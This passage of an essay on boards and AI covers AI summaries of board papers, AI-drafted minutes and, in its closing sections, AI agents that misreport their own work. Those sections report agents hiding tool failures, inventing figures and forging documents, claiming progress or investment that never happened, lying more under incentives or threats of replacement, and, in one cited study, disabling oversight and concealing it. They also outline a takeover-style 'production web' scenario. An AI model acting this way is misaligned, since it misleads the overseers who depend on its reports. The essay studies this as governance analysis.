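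### When management has already written a summary

A board paper usually opens with management's executive summary, so a director who uses AI to summarize the paper may have two short versions of the same material. Whether the AI summary helps the director catch mistakes in management's version depends on what the AI reads and whether it makes the same mistakes.

Suppose management's summary and the director's AI each miss one warning in ten. These rates are again invented. The table shows what happens to 1,000 warnings in the full pack.

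| What the AI reads, and what it misses | Warnings the director never sees |
|---|---|
| The whole pack, with errors unrelated to management's | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 warnings |
| The whole pack, with the same errors as management | 10%, or 100 warnings |
| Only management's summary, with the director reading only the AI's version | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%, or 190 warnings |

In the last case, management's summary leaves out 100 warnings and the AI then misses a tenth of the remaining 900, so 190 are lost in total. A director could end up in this position without realising it, for example by giving the tool only the first page of each paper. The same AI can find nine in ten of the warnings that management's summary left out if it is given the full papers, but it can almost double the number lost if it is given only the summary.

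When the AI does read the whole pack, the director probably misses between 1% and 10% of the warnings. If the AI misses half of the warnings that management missed, for example, the director misses 5%. The errors will overlap because people and models both tend to miss material in appendices, and because management may have written its summary with the same model that the director uses.

Lee and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how far different models' errors overlap. Summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same view of the company about 75% of the time. An ordinary summary changed the view in roughly 28% of cases. Two models with that rate would agree at most 60% of the time if their errors were unrelated, and always if their errors were identical. The models therefore shared many errors but not all. A second summary is more useful to a director if a different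 model writes it, and the points where the two summaries disagree are good ones to check in the board paper.

Management can also leave a warning out of the summary on purpose. If the warning is still elsewhere in the pack, an AI that reads the whole pack might be very useful, because it has no reason to protect the manager who wrote the summary.

### Readers who stop saying "I don't know"

A director who has read a summary of the whole board pack may not feel that anything is missing, whereas one who has read half the papers knows which ones are left and can ask a colleague or manager about them.

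*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which Ferreira and Li cite, reports five experiments on this feeling with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult an AI. The researchers chose questions that this AI almost always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

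The table shows the experiment that also measured confidence, with 812 participants. Half of them gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence out of 100 | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

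People with access to AI gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right by themselves. Financial incentives made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but hardly changed their confidence.

In another of the experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Board software that shows an AI summary above every paper might have a similar effect on directors who never asked for one.

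The AI was wrong by design, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI summaries mislead people. If the AI had usually been right, answering more questions would have been an improvement. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is reliable. Directors also have more at stake than the participants' ten cents, and they can discuss a paper with each other before they vote.

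Other experiments suggest the same thing, however. Marcoccia and colleagues describe work by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied how accurate an AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Liu and Liu cite an experiment by Croom (2026) in which using an AI assistant improved investors' judgement less than it raised their belief that they were better informed than others.

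This confidence could lead directors to ask fewer questions. The Chinese investors asked more when they had a summary, but they were following a live meeting in which managers were expected to reply. A director reading alone the night before a board meeting can get an immediate answer only from the AI. If the summary seems to cover the warehouse project, the director may not raise it the next day, and the manager will not have to explain the delay.

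## Minutes drafted by AI

If a director does question the late warehouse at the meeting, the minutes may later be the only evidence of it. Directors forget, managers leave, and many companies destroy the company secretary's notes once the board has approved the minutes.

### What minutes are for

Executives use the minutes to find out what the board decided and what they must now do. Directors use them at the next meeting to check whether the executives have done it. Courts and regulators use them as evidence, and tend to trust them more than anyone's memory.

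*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Governance Institute of Australia, a professional association for company secretaries, gives the example of James Hardie, a maker of building materials. In February 2001 its board set up a foundation to compensate people harmed by its asbestos products. The minutes, which the company's lawyers had drafted before the meeting, recorded that the directors had approved a draft announcement, which misleadingly said the foundation had enough money to pay all claims. The non-executive directors later denied approving it, but in 2012 Australia's highest court found that they had. The court relied heavily on the minutes, which the board had accepted at a later meeting.

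The two institutes also warn that a court may doubt whether a board considered a subject that its minutes don't mention. Recording that directors "noted" a paper on a major risk is unlikely to persuade a judge that they thought about it.

### Two accurate minutes of one exchange

Suppose management asks the board for another £8 million to finish the warehouse. A director says, "I'm not comfortable approving this until we've seen the builder's accounts." The finance chief answers that the builder has given assurances about its finances. The chair calls it a fair point but adds that work will stop on Friday without the money. Nobody votes against. The secretary could write either of these:

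- "The board discussed the builder's financial position and noted management's assurances. It approved a further £8 million."
- "A director questioned whether the board should approve further funding before it had seen the builder's accounts. Management replied that the builder had given assurances about its finances. The board approved a further £8 million because work would otherwise stop."

Both versions are true. But if the builder goes bankrupt, a reader of the first would conclude that the directors had accepted the assurances without objection. It also wouldn't remind anyone reading it before the next meeting to ask for the accounts. The second version avoids both problems and is only 23 words longer.

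It also follows the Australian advice to record significant questions and management's answers in neutral language, usually without naming the director. The institutes don't want minutes to list who said what, because the board decides as a group and directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold to test it. The minutes should, however, record abstentions and votes against a decision. The director in the example voted in favour, so the minutes would not normally record who raised the objection. A director who wants to be named can ask the secretary to note the comment, though the institutes advise thinking carefully first.

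### From recording to approved minutes

An AI minute tool uses speech recognition software to turn a recording of the meeting into text, divide the text by speaker and try to identify each speaker. A language model then sorts the transcript by agenda item, condenses the discussion and lists decisions and actions. The secretary edits this draft, and the board approves it as before.

*BoardPro launches AI Minutes for board meeting drafts* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a tool from a New Zealand company whose software more than 4,000 boards use. The secretary uploads a transcript from Zoom or Microsoft Teams, since BoardPro doesn't record meetings itself, and the tool matches it to the agenda. It takes names and technical terms from the board papers, gives each action an owner and a due date, and can imitate the style of the board's earlier minutes. BoardPro deletes the transcript after processing.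 One early customer, a trade association, also took its own minutes and reported that it "didn't change a single line" of the AI's draft. This is one satisfied customer in a product launch, but other boards could sensibly test the tool the same way.

The University of Cambridge, which has more than 200 formal committees, is running a larger trial. According to ai@cam's *How AI is helping reduce the burden of committee administration* (2026), staff are comparing Microsoft Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT on minutes and other paperwork for ten committees. They don't use AI for highly confidential discussions, and they delete recordings once the notes are final. Jackie Hall, one of the two managers in charge, says the drafts are "about 80% of the way there".

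The trial had not reported measured savings by October 2026. It is meant to cut the time spent on minutes and similar work by more than half, and the other manager, Jo Craigwood, thinks that halving the time for minutes could save around 25 working days a year. That is plausible, because the ten committees together hold 40 to 80 meetings a year and Hall says that writing up one council meeting can take a whole day. If each meeting took a day to write up and AI halved that, a company with eight board meetings and three committees that each meet five times a year would save about 11 or 12 days of a secretary's time. This would help the secretary but is a small saving for a large company, so a few serious errors could easily outweigh it.

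### What the tools get wrong

No published study appears to have measured errors in AI-drafted board minutes. The closest evidence is from other kinds of meetings, and much of it was produced by companies that sell meeting software.

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems assign tasks to the right person. The researchers, who work for the note-taking company Otter.ai, generated 570 hours of simulated meetings with computer voices, so they knew who had agreed to do what. On 238 of these meetings, a system built from OpenAI models scored 48.5% when it had only the audio. Adding its own notes of earlier meetings raised the score to 50.4%, and adding voice samples, staff lists, emails and slides as well raised it to 69.0%. Under stricter marking, a system built from Google models rose from 6.9% to 63.0%. In one case the OpenAI system gave Devon Ashby's task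 to a "Bevan" and then to a "Devin", and got the name right only when it had the company's documents.

Speakers should be easier to tell apart in board meetings, because the same ten or so people attend each time and anyone who joins online from their own computer is already identified by name. It is harder when directors share one microphone in a meeting room.

In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), Microsoft researchers Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues looked at a wider range of errors. They used software to question AI assistants about 20 transcripts of design, research and parliamentary meetings. The software learned which kinds of question the assistants got wrong and asked more questions of those kinds. Another AI graded the answers for faithfulness and completeness. The table shows the number of failures out of roughly 3,400 questions for each model, calculated from the published percentages.

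| What the assistant did | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned a vague remark into a definite claim | 148 | 86 | 52 |
| Gave a figure or a complete list without support | 66 | 75 | 36 |
| Credited the wrong speaker | 102 | 47 | 19 |
| Presented a tentative view as a decision | 65 | 61 | 15 |
| Invented or embellished an action | 52 | 29 | 28 |
| All failures, including other kinds | 523 | 349 | 177 |

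The newest of the three models made far fewer mistakes about speakers and decisions, but it invented about as many actions as GPT-4.1. If minutes record an invented action, an executive may carry out something the board never asked for, or a court may ask why nobody did it. The failure rates would be lower in ordinary use, because these questions were chosen to find weaknesses. In a comparison on five of the transcripts, 7.1% of targeted questions produced a failure, compared with 2.9% of untargeted ones. Answering questions is also a different task from drafting minutes, and stronger models have come out since.

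GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about the informal design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people speak in turn. A chair who stops directors from talking over each other may therefore get better minutes, though the failures on parliamentary sessions were more often severe.

Sometimes the transcript is at fault. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, report on the software behind Cisco's Webex meetings. In a month's sample of 2,178 transcripts, 254 (about 12%) were both noisy and of poor quality. They also compared three models' summaries of 114 meetings. The newest model left out the least, but its summaries were not significantly more accurate than the others'.

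AI does better on formal votes. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a language model with a human coder on seven Californian city council meetings. The model found 102 of the 133 issues the human had listed, and its vote counts were highly accurate. Most of the issues it missed were routine procedure, such as requests for a closed session. These hardly matter to someone studying local politics, but minutes need them because a decision may be invalid without them.

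AI-drafted minutes are more likely to omit the director's objection to the warehouse funding than a vote, because the objection was a single remark that the rest of the board did not take up. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public consultations tend to under-represent minority views. Those summaries condensed hundreds of written comments, so the result may not apply to a board of ten. But AI summaries of company reports also lose caveats, and a tool asked to be brief might well produce the first version of the warehouse minutes.

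Social work shows what can happen when errors get past the human check. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the use of AI transcription in social work, and the charity CARE (2026) summarises its findings. At least 85 local authorities use such tools. Social workers saved time, but some reported "gibberish" and false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accepted full responsibility for the records, but differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were and what they thought human review meant. Unlike a busy social worker, a company secretary has several directors who will also read the draft, though those short of time may only glance at it.

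### Why the guidance keeps AI in a supporting role

The Australian institutes accept that companies may use AI to draft minutes, but not as the only tool. They advise the secretary to keep taking notes to check the draft against. They suggest that listed companies and those in heavily regulated industries may prefer not to use AI for minutes at all. Australian law requires a record signed by the chair, so a transcript can't replace minutes.

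They also identify two ways a draft could favour some people over others. It may give too much weight to whoever talks most or sits nearest the microphone. And if the tool uses board papers as well as the transcript, it may treat management's recommendation as the main content and leave out directors' challenges to it.

The second warning applies to products like BoardPro's, which read the papers. But Porada and colleagues found that company documents make names and figures much more accurate, so withholding them would lead to more errors in both. A board could reduce the risk by having the tool use the papers only to correct names, figures and technical terms, and base its account of the discussion on the transcript alone. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works.

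The newest British guidance, Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Digital Boardroom Governance* (November 2026), lists the other records that an online meeting leaves behind: recordings, transcripts, chat histories, AI summaries and action logs. It raises the question of which one counts if they differ from the approved minutes. *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance that draws on that guidance, recommends settling this in advance with a written policy. Under the policy, AI transcripts and summaries would be temporary aids, and only the minutes approved at the next meeting would be the official record.

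### Keeping or deleting the transcript

British companies must keep board minutes for at least ten years. Clifford Chance warns that a transcript might also count as a record the company has to keep, which is one reason to label it a temporary aid. The firm advises deleting AI material once the board has approved the minutes, and checking that the software really deletes it.

Once a lawsuit or investigation is likely, the company must stop deleting anything relevant, including transcripts, and the other side can usually demand to see what it has kept. A briefing on Mondaq describes a 2026 Delaware case in which a chief executive had asked a chatbot how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the sellers of a business. The court used the conversation as evidence of motive and noted that some logs were missing.

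AI minute-taking can put legal privilege at risk. Privilege lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court, but the company can lose that protection by sharing them too widely. This could happen by accident if the software sends the transcript to everyone invited to the meeting, including a manager who attended for one item. Clifford Chance therefore suggests sending such guests separate invitations and switching the tool off when lawyers give sensitive advice. Discussing a legal problem with an AI tool does not make the conversation privileged, because the tool is not a lawyer. American courts disagree about material that people prepare with AI for a lawsuit. A court in New York refused to protect an executive's documents, while one in Michigan protected those of a man who was representing himself.

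### Does recording make directors less frank?

Lawyers often warn that directors will speak less freely if they know a machine is recording them. The best evidence for this comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after a delay of several years.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare discussions before and after the change. They found that members prepared better because others would see their contributions, but also avoided disagreeing. Their measure of members' influence suggests that better preparation mattered more. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage also studied the change but were gloomier about it, writing that it had "deadened the debate" and reduced the number of challenges to the chairman, Alan Greenspan (quoted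 in Naked Capitalism, *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?*, 2008).

For a board, fewer challenges to a powerful chief executive would be a serious loss, even if directors read their papers more carefully. The comparison is imperfect because the economists knew that the public would eventually read their words, while a board transcript normally stays private and may not be kept for long. But directors can be personally liable for what a transcript reveals.

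People seem more willing to be recorded if they are promised that the recording will be deleted. *AutoMeet* (2025) surveyed 41 people in automotive engineering, and most were willing on that condition. Only four mentioned that recording inhibits open discussion, and 12 were worried about confidential information. Boards may be more wary, because directors have more to fear from a lawsuit than engineers discussing a car part.

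### Delaware gives formal records more weight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before deciding whether to sue. Courts have sometimes let them see directors' emails, particularly when the formal records were thin. In March 2025 the state narrowed this right by amending section 220 of its General Corporation Law. The records shareholders can normally inspect are now listed in the law and include the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials given to directors in connection with their decisions, but not emails.

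If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to hand over their functional equivalent. A shareholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary.

Minutes and board papers therefore now matter more in deciding whether a shareholder has a case. They could already be decisive. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and partly for that reason Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors proceed in 2019. Under the new rules, directors who discuss a risk have more reason to make sure the minutes show it.

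An AI transcript is not on the list, so a company with proper minutes can usually keep it out of an inspection. A company that kept transcripts but neglected its minutes might have to produce the transcripts as the equivalent of minutes. Even a company with proper minutes may have to hand over a transcript later, when the court in a lawsuit orders both sides to exchange evidence.

### When a transcript would protect directors

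The change in Delaware also gives more weight to records that management largely writes, because the company secretary who drafts the minutes is often also a manager, as Paula Martin was at Star. If Star's non-executive directors pressed management harder than Justice Lee could tell from the minutes, a transcript would have proved it.

Lawyers who advise companies to delete transcripts are mostly thinking of the damage these could do to the company, but a director's interests may be different. The Australian institutes acknowledge that a director's own notes can help in court if they show careful questioning. A transcript would be more convincing because the director did not write it. It would be equally convincing evidence that a director had said nothing, and an opposing lawyer could quote any joke or half-formed idea in it out of context.

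Directors could get much of the protection without keeping transcripts for years. The company would keep the transcript until the board approves the minutes, so that any director could check the draft against it. Few directors would read the transcript of a three-hour meeting, but AI could list every question, objection and request for information, and mark those missing from the draft. The list should go to the chair or another non-executive director as well as the secretary. In the warehouse example, the list would show that the draft left out the request for the builder's accounts while there was still time to add it.

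## AI agents that report on their own work

A transcript can prove that a manager answered a director's question about the warehouse, but not that the answer was true. If an AI agent did the work, the manager may not know whether the answer was true.

Suppose the retailer has an agent that tracks the builder's progress. Each week it compares the builder's invoices with the budget and sends the warehouse manager a half-page report. One week the invoice system is down. The agent could report that it couldn't read the invoices, or it could estimate the figure from earlier weeks and report that spending is on track. If the report doesn't label the figure as an estimate, the manager will put it in the board paper believing it came from the invoices.

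When an AI agent misreports its own work, it is possible that nobody knows the truth, whereas a manager who uses AI to slant a report does. At Enron and Star, executives knew facts that their boards didn't, and investigators later found those facts in emails and interviews. Justice Lee could penalise Bekier and Martin for what they knew and didn't pass on. A manager who never learned of an agent's failure would have nothing to pass on, though a court might ask why they hadn't checked.

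### A definition that ignores intention

Researchers have studied since at least the 1970s how employees hide failure from their superiors to protect their image or avoid punishment. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, applied the idea to AI agents. They distinguish an agent's trajectory from its final report. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent did and what happened each time, including every error message. The final report is what the agent tells the user, who normally sees nothing else. Upward deception occurs when

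success judged from the final report > success judged from the trajectory

Success is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The condition therefore holds only when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure.

The definition is easy to apply because nobody has to work out what the agent intended. But it also covers honest mistakes, such as when an agent misreads an error message. And it treats success as all or nothing, whereas an agent writing a real progress report is more likely to exaggerate a partial success.

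### What agents did when their tools failed

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 simple tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. They removed any wording that put pressure on the agent or warned it against making things up. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the tasks. GPT-5 judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

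| What went wrong | What the agent did without disclosing it | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Gave an answer anyway | 27.5% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Gave an answer anyway | 55.0% | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Used the similar file | 2.5% | 53.6% | 90.0% |
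| The agent had no tool to download a document | Didn't mention the failed download | 30.0% | 72.0% | 97.5% |
| The document didn't exist | Didn't mention that it was missing | 0% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 concealed the failure in 11 of 40 tasks and Kimi K2 in 39. Many boards now receive figures for Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers. In one case, an agent looked for a company's Scope 3 figure, found nothing, then picked a specific number and added a plausible explanation.

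Some agents that couldn't get a document wrote it themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and 45% of those where the document didn't exist. The files included medical records and policy reports. A manager who looked in the folder would have found a file with the right name and believable contents. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting an agent as honest if it left any hint that the file was a placeholder. GPT-5 often invented the nonexistent documents too, but it scored 0% on those tasks because it labelled what it had invented.

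Many of the file-reading tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Guo and colleagues then removed that requirement for three of the models that had concealed the most, and concealment fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Board papers also depend on templates, and a box for the completion date leaves little room for "we could not find out". Companies could easily add that as a permitted answer.

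The researchers also told the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual. Concealment fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. The paper's abstract calls such reductions "limited", which understates a cut of 40 to 61% from adding a few sentences to the instructions. But if an agent still hides a quarter of its failures, a board can't rely on it without checks.

These percentages apply only to tasks that the researchers had made impossible. Suppose that an agent does 1,000 tasks in a quarter and something blocks 5% of them, a figure invented for illustration. If it conceals failures at the average rate for the broken reading tool, the result is:

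- Blocked tasks: 1,000 × 5% = 50
- Failures it conceals: 50 × 62.5% = about 31
- Failures it reports: 19

The board would read that the agent had completed 981 tasks, when it had completed 950. The reported success rate would be only slightly wrong, but the board would hear of fewer than half of the failures.

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents do this partly because developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete. A tool failure also reaches the agent as one line of text among many, with no penalty attached, so the agent may treat it as minor and fill in the missing information itself.

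### Newer models and stronger temptations

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested nine newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each. The neutral version contained only routine requirements, while the other added one of four inducements:

- pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement
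- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that trusts the agent's own statement that it has reviewed a file
- a conflict, such as a department that wants to keep its original conclusion despite new evidence

The facts and tools were otherwise the same. Claude Fable 5 judged the results and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100. The table gives average deception rates across the nine models.

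| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with progress reports | 31% | 87% |

The long projects most resemble the work that boards hear about. New facts arrive partway through, and the agent has to correct what it reported earlier. Human managers also find this hard, which is one reason they keep reporting late projects as "on track" for so long.

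Honesty in the neutral version did not reliably predict honesty when there was an inducement to deceive. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral long projects and in almost all of those with an inducement. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most honest model on long projects, the rate rose from 1.5% to 48%. A company that tries out an agent in a quiet month may therefore learn little about how it will report just before the end of the financial year.

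Incentives had more effect than threats. In the tool-use tasks, they produced the highest deception rate in eight of the nine models. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% when Xu and colleagues combined all four, and it refused far more tasks. Apparently the combination looked suspicious, while a single incentive looked like ordinary business. A manager could easily write such an incentive into an agent's instructions without meaning to encourage deception.

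With an inducement, agents deceived in 73% of finance and organisational management tasks and 37% of software engineering tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that software is easier to check, because anyone can run it to see whether it works. Most of what boards read about is closer to finance than to software engineering.

The 10% in the neutral tool-use tasks and the 62.5% that Guo and colleagues found measure different things, because Xu and colleagues broke the tools in only some of their tasks. Agents may have become much more honest, but we can't conclude that by comparing these two figures.

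OpenAI's own tests suggest progress. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The figure covers serious misbehaviour in general, so it doesn't show whether the newer model's reports are also more candid about tasks it failed to complete.

### HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents

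Laboratory tasks last minutes and have a known right answer. In June 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to ordinary business when he founded HurumoAI, a company whose other staff were all AI agents. The agents had job titles, email addresses and phone numbers. Asked to build an app, they produced Sloth Surf, which browses the web for people tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary.

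Ratliff said in Scientific American's interview *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that agents would phone him unprompted to describe a day's work they had not done. He estimated that "like, 10 percent" of what they told him was made up. Rock-Torcivia (2026) writes in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ash, the agent serving as chief technology officer, once reported in detail that the app's performance on mobile phones had improved by 40%, although no development work had taken place. Ratliff wrote in *Wired* that the same update described user tests that had never happened. Kyle, the agent serving as co-chief executive, claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment.

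Anything an agent made up also went into its memory of past events as fact, and the agent then repeated it as true. An agent that invents a user test in May might therefore cite the results in July, and would find them in its own notes if anyone asked.

Ratliff's 10% is an offhand remark, not a measurement, but a rate like that would make most reports unreliable. If a report makes 20 statements and each independently has a 10% chance of being invented, the chance that none is invented is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

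Ratliff got the agents to build a working prototype within three months by giving them a highly structured way of working. But they rarely kept a task going without constant prompting, and he found that being the only human executive meant more work, because he had to keep checking what was real.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI can run businesses, started with vending machines. By August 2025 it had seven, and it monitored the agents running them for deception and other misbehaviour, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened a shop, Andon Market, and made an agent called Luna the manager. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs legally employs. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 during the events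 below and on Claude Fable 5.2 by December, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows.

Thirteen days after the shop opened, someone on an internet forum asked for logs showing which decisions were the AI's and which were made by humans. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business* with its own account and no logs. It wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and went to its owners, whom it calls "the Board", about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts. It said that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without approval that week, but had immediately reported a fault in the checkout.

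The account may well be accurate, and the division of work it describes is sensible. But the person received a report instead of the record they had asked for. Luna also decided what to escalate, just as managers decide what goes in a board pack.

The weakness of that arrangement became clear over the summer. Luna had written an employee handbook with an attendance policy, and one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna took no action under the policy for weeks because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to an Andon Labs blog post quoted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). When someone at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to find the handbook, Luna noticed the lateness and advised a formal warning. That person told Luna about earlier warnings and asked whether the employee was "really the right fit", which Andon Labs later called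 a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after this, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a *Time* article. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The published accounts disagree on who had warned the employee. Stan (2026) wrote in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. According to the consultancy, Luna had told staff not to worry about being late, and learned from the Andon Labs employee that several warnings had been given offline. Luna's logs could show which messages it sent, but not conversations between people in the shop.

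Luna no longer had the rule that made lateness a problem, so it had no reason to report one. Nothing suggests that it hid the lateness, but a board would have been no better informed than if it had lied.

### What the owners could check and a quarterly board could not

Ratliff and Andon Labs were both close to the work. The table compares what they could look at with what a board that met quarterly and relied on written reports would probably see.

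| What happened | What the owner could check | What a quarterly board would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Ash reported progress that nobody had made | The app and its code | An encouraging figure for mobile performance |
| Kyle claimed a seven-figure investment | The bank account | A line in the chief executive's report, until the accounts contradicted it |
| Luna forgot its attendance policy | The handbook, the rota and the shop's cameras | Total staff costs |
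| Luna bought stock without approval | Card statements and Luna's logs | Totals for sales and stock |

The false investment is the easiest to catch because the bank keeps its own record. The mobile performance figure is much harder to catch. A director might ask how Ash measured it, but if the question went back to Ash, the answer could be made up too.

The long gap between board meetings makes this worse. At five shifts a week, 23 shifts take less than five weeks, so the whole attendance problem could have started and ended between two meetings. At HurumoAI, a false statement made just after one meeting would have had almost three months to spread through the agents' memories before the next.

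A board also couldn't make up for this by reviewing every decision. Luna's "dozens" of decisions a day means at least two dozen, or about 2,200 a quarter. Directors who spent an entire meeting of 3 hours and 48 minutes on them would have about six seconds for each. No board should review orders of tinned fish, but it would depend on a person or an AI to pick out the few decisions that mattered.

Both companies were tiny, and their owners were running experiments. In a large company, several managers stand between the agents and the board, and some of them will notice when a figure looks wrong. But each may assume that someone lower down has checked it.

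### Mistakes, habits and deliberate concealment

A false report from an agent could have any of three explanations:

- Error: the agent's information is wrong or incomplete, and the report reflects it.
- Learned overstatement: the agent's own record shows a failure, but its training has led it to write reports that sound complete.
- Deliberate concealment: the agent writes a false report to stop someone finding out, as a means to some goal.

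Luna's silence about the attendance policy was an error. Some of the later falsehoods at HurumoAI were also errors, since an agent can repeat an invented fact because it is recorded in its notes. That does not explain why an agent invented the fact in the first place.

Error can't explain much of what Guo and colleagues found. In several cases, the record of the agent's steps contains a line such as "Extracted value: None", followed by a confident answer. Lack of ability also can't explain the jump from 10% to 51% in Xu and colleagues' paired tasks, because the agents received the same facts in both versions.

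It is harder to separate learned overstatement from deliberate concealment. Forging a document takes extra steps, which suggests concealment, but an agent that carries on as if a download had worked may forge one because it needs something to analyse. A few sentences of instruction about honesty removed about half of the concealment. That fits a learned habit better than a deliberate plan, since an agent determined to hide its failures would have had little reason to comply.

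The strongest evidence for deliberate concealment in these two studies is that agents deceived more when they had something to gain. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed and interpret their results that way. But they judged only what the agents wrote and did, which can't reveal a goal. Mentioning rankings and deadlines may just shift an agent's attention from describing its work accurately to finishing the task. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that comes closer to showing intent, in which models tried to disable the systems that oversaw them and hid this when developers questioned them.

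Learned overstatement therefore seems the best explanation for most of these false reports. Deliberate concealment occurs in tests designed to provoke it, but nobody has shown that it is common in routine business tasks. Errors, overstatement and concealment look the same to a director, since each produces a sentence such as "user testing is complete", but they call for different remedies. Better memory and clearer error messages would prevent many errors, while instructions and training can reduce overstatement. None of these measures would protect much against an agent trying to avoid detection.

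### Companies that nobody understands

Even perfectly honest agents might leave a board in the dark. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, through a scenario he called the production web:

1. Companies buy AI tools that recommend business decisions. Managers find that the tools can run their departments for them, and some chief executives hand over their jobs too.
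2. Automated companies negotiate and decide faster, so competitors have to automate or fall behind.
3. These companies trade increasingly with each other, until together they can operate without anyone else. They replace their remaining workers and pay them off generously.
4. Their products are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm in court. They also stop using ordinary money, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.
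5. The boards still exist, but their members are overwhelmed and can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

In Critch's story, the companies pursue aims that came from their software's initial training for productivity, and they eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

The argument depends more on competition than on dishonesty. Even if no company wants a board that understands nothing, a board that insists on following each important decision will slow its company down, and a faster rival may take its customers. Every report in the scenario could be true, so Guo and colleagues' test would find no deception. Management wouldn't understand the company either, so the gap in knowledge would no longer be between directors and management.

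Critch's scenario is a story, with no estimate of how likely it is. Its least plausible step is probably the disappearance of the paper trail. Tax authorities, lenders and auditors require accounts in ordinary money, and a company that couldn't explain itself to them would soon be in difficulty. Courts might object too, since the Star judgment holds that directors who can't cope with the information they are given must get it changed.

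The trials above are also a long way from the production web. Andon Market had not made a profit by August 2026, and HurumoAI's agents tended to stop working unless Ratliff prompted them. That is only mildly reassuring, because HurumoAI started with mid-2025 models and agents have improved greatly since. The competitive pressure in step 2 seems realistic, because a manager who can get a finished report in seconds already has a reason not to spend a day checking it.

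### Checking reports against logs

AI agents can leave a much better record of their work than people do, although the regulators in Critch's story have none to examine. Software can log every file an agent opens, every message it sends and every error it receives. Andrew Fastow's conversations left no record unless someone took notes, and the Senate's investigators had to use documents and interviews to piece together what Enron's directors had learned. A company can make the comparison in Guo and colleagues' definition directly, by reading an agent's trajectory alongside its report.

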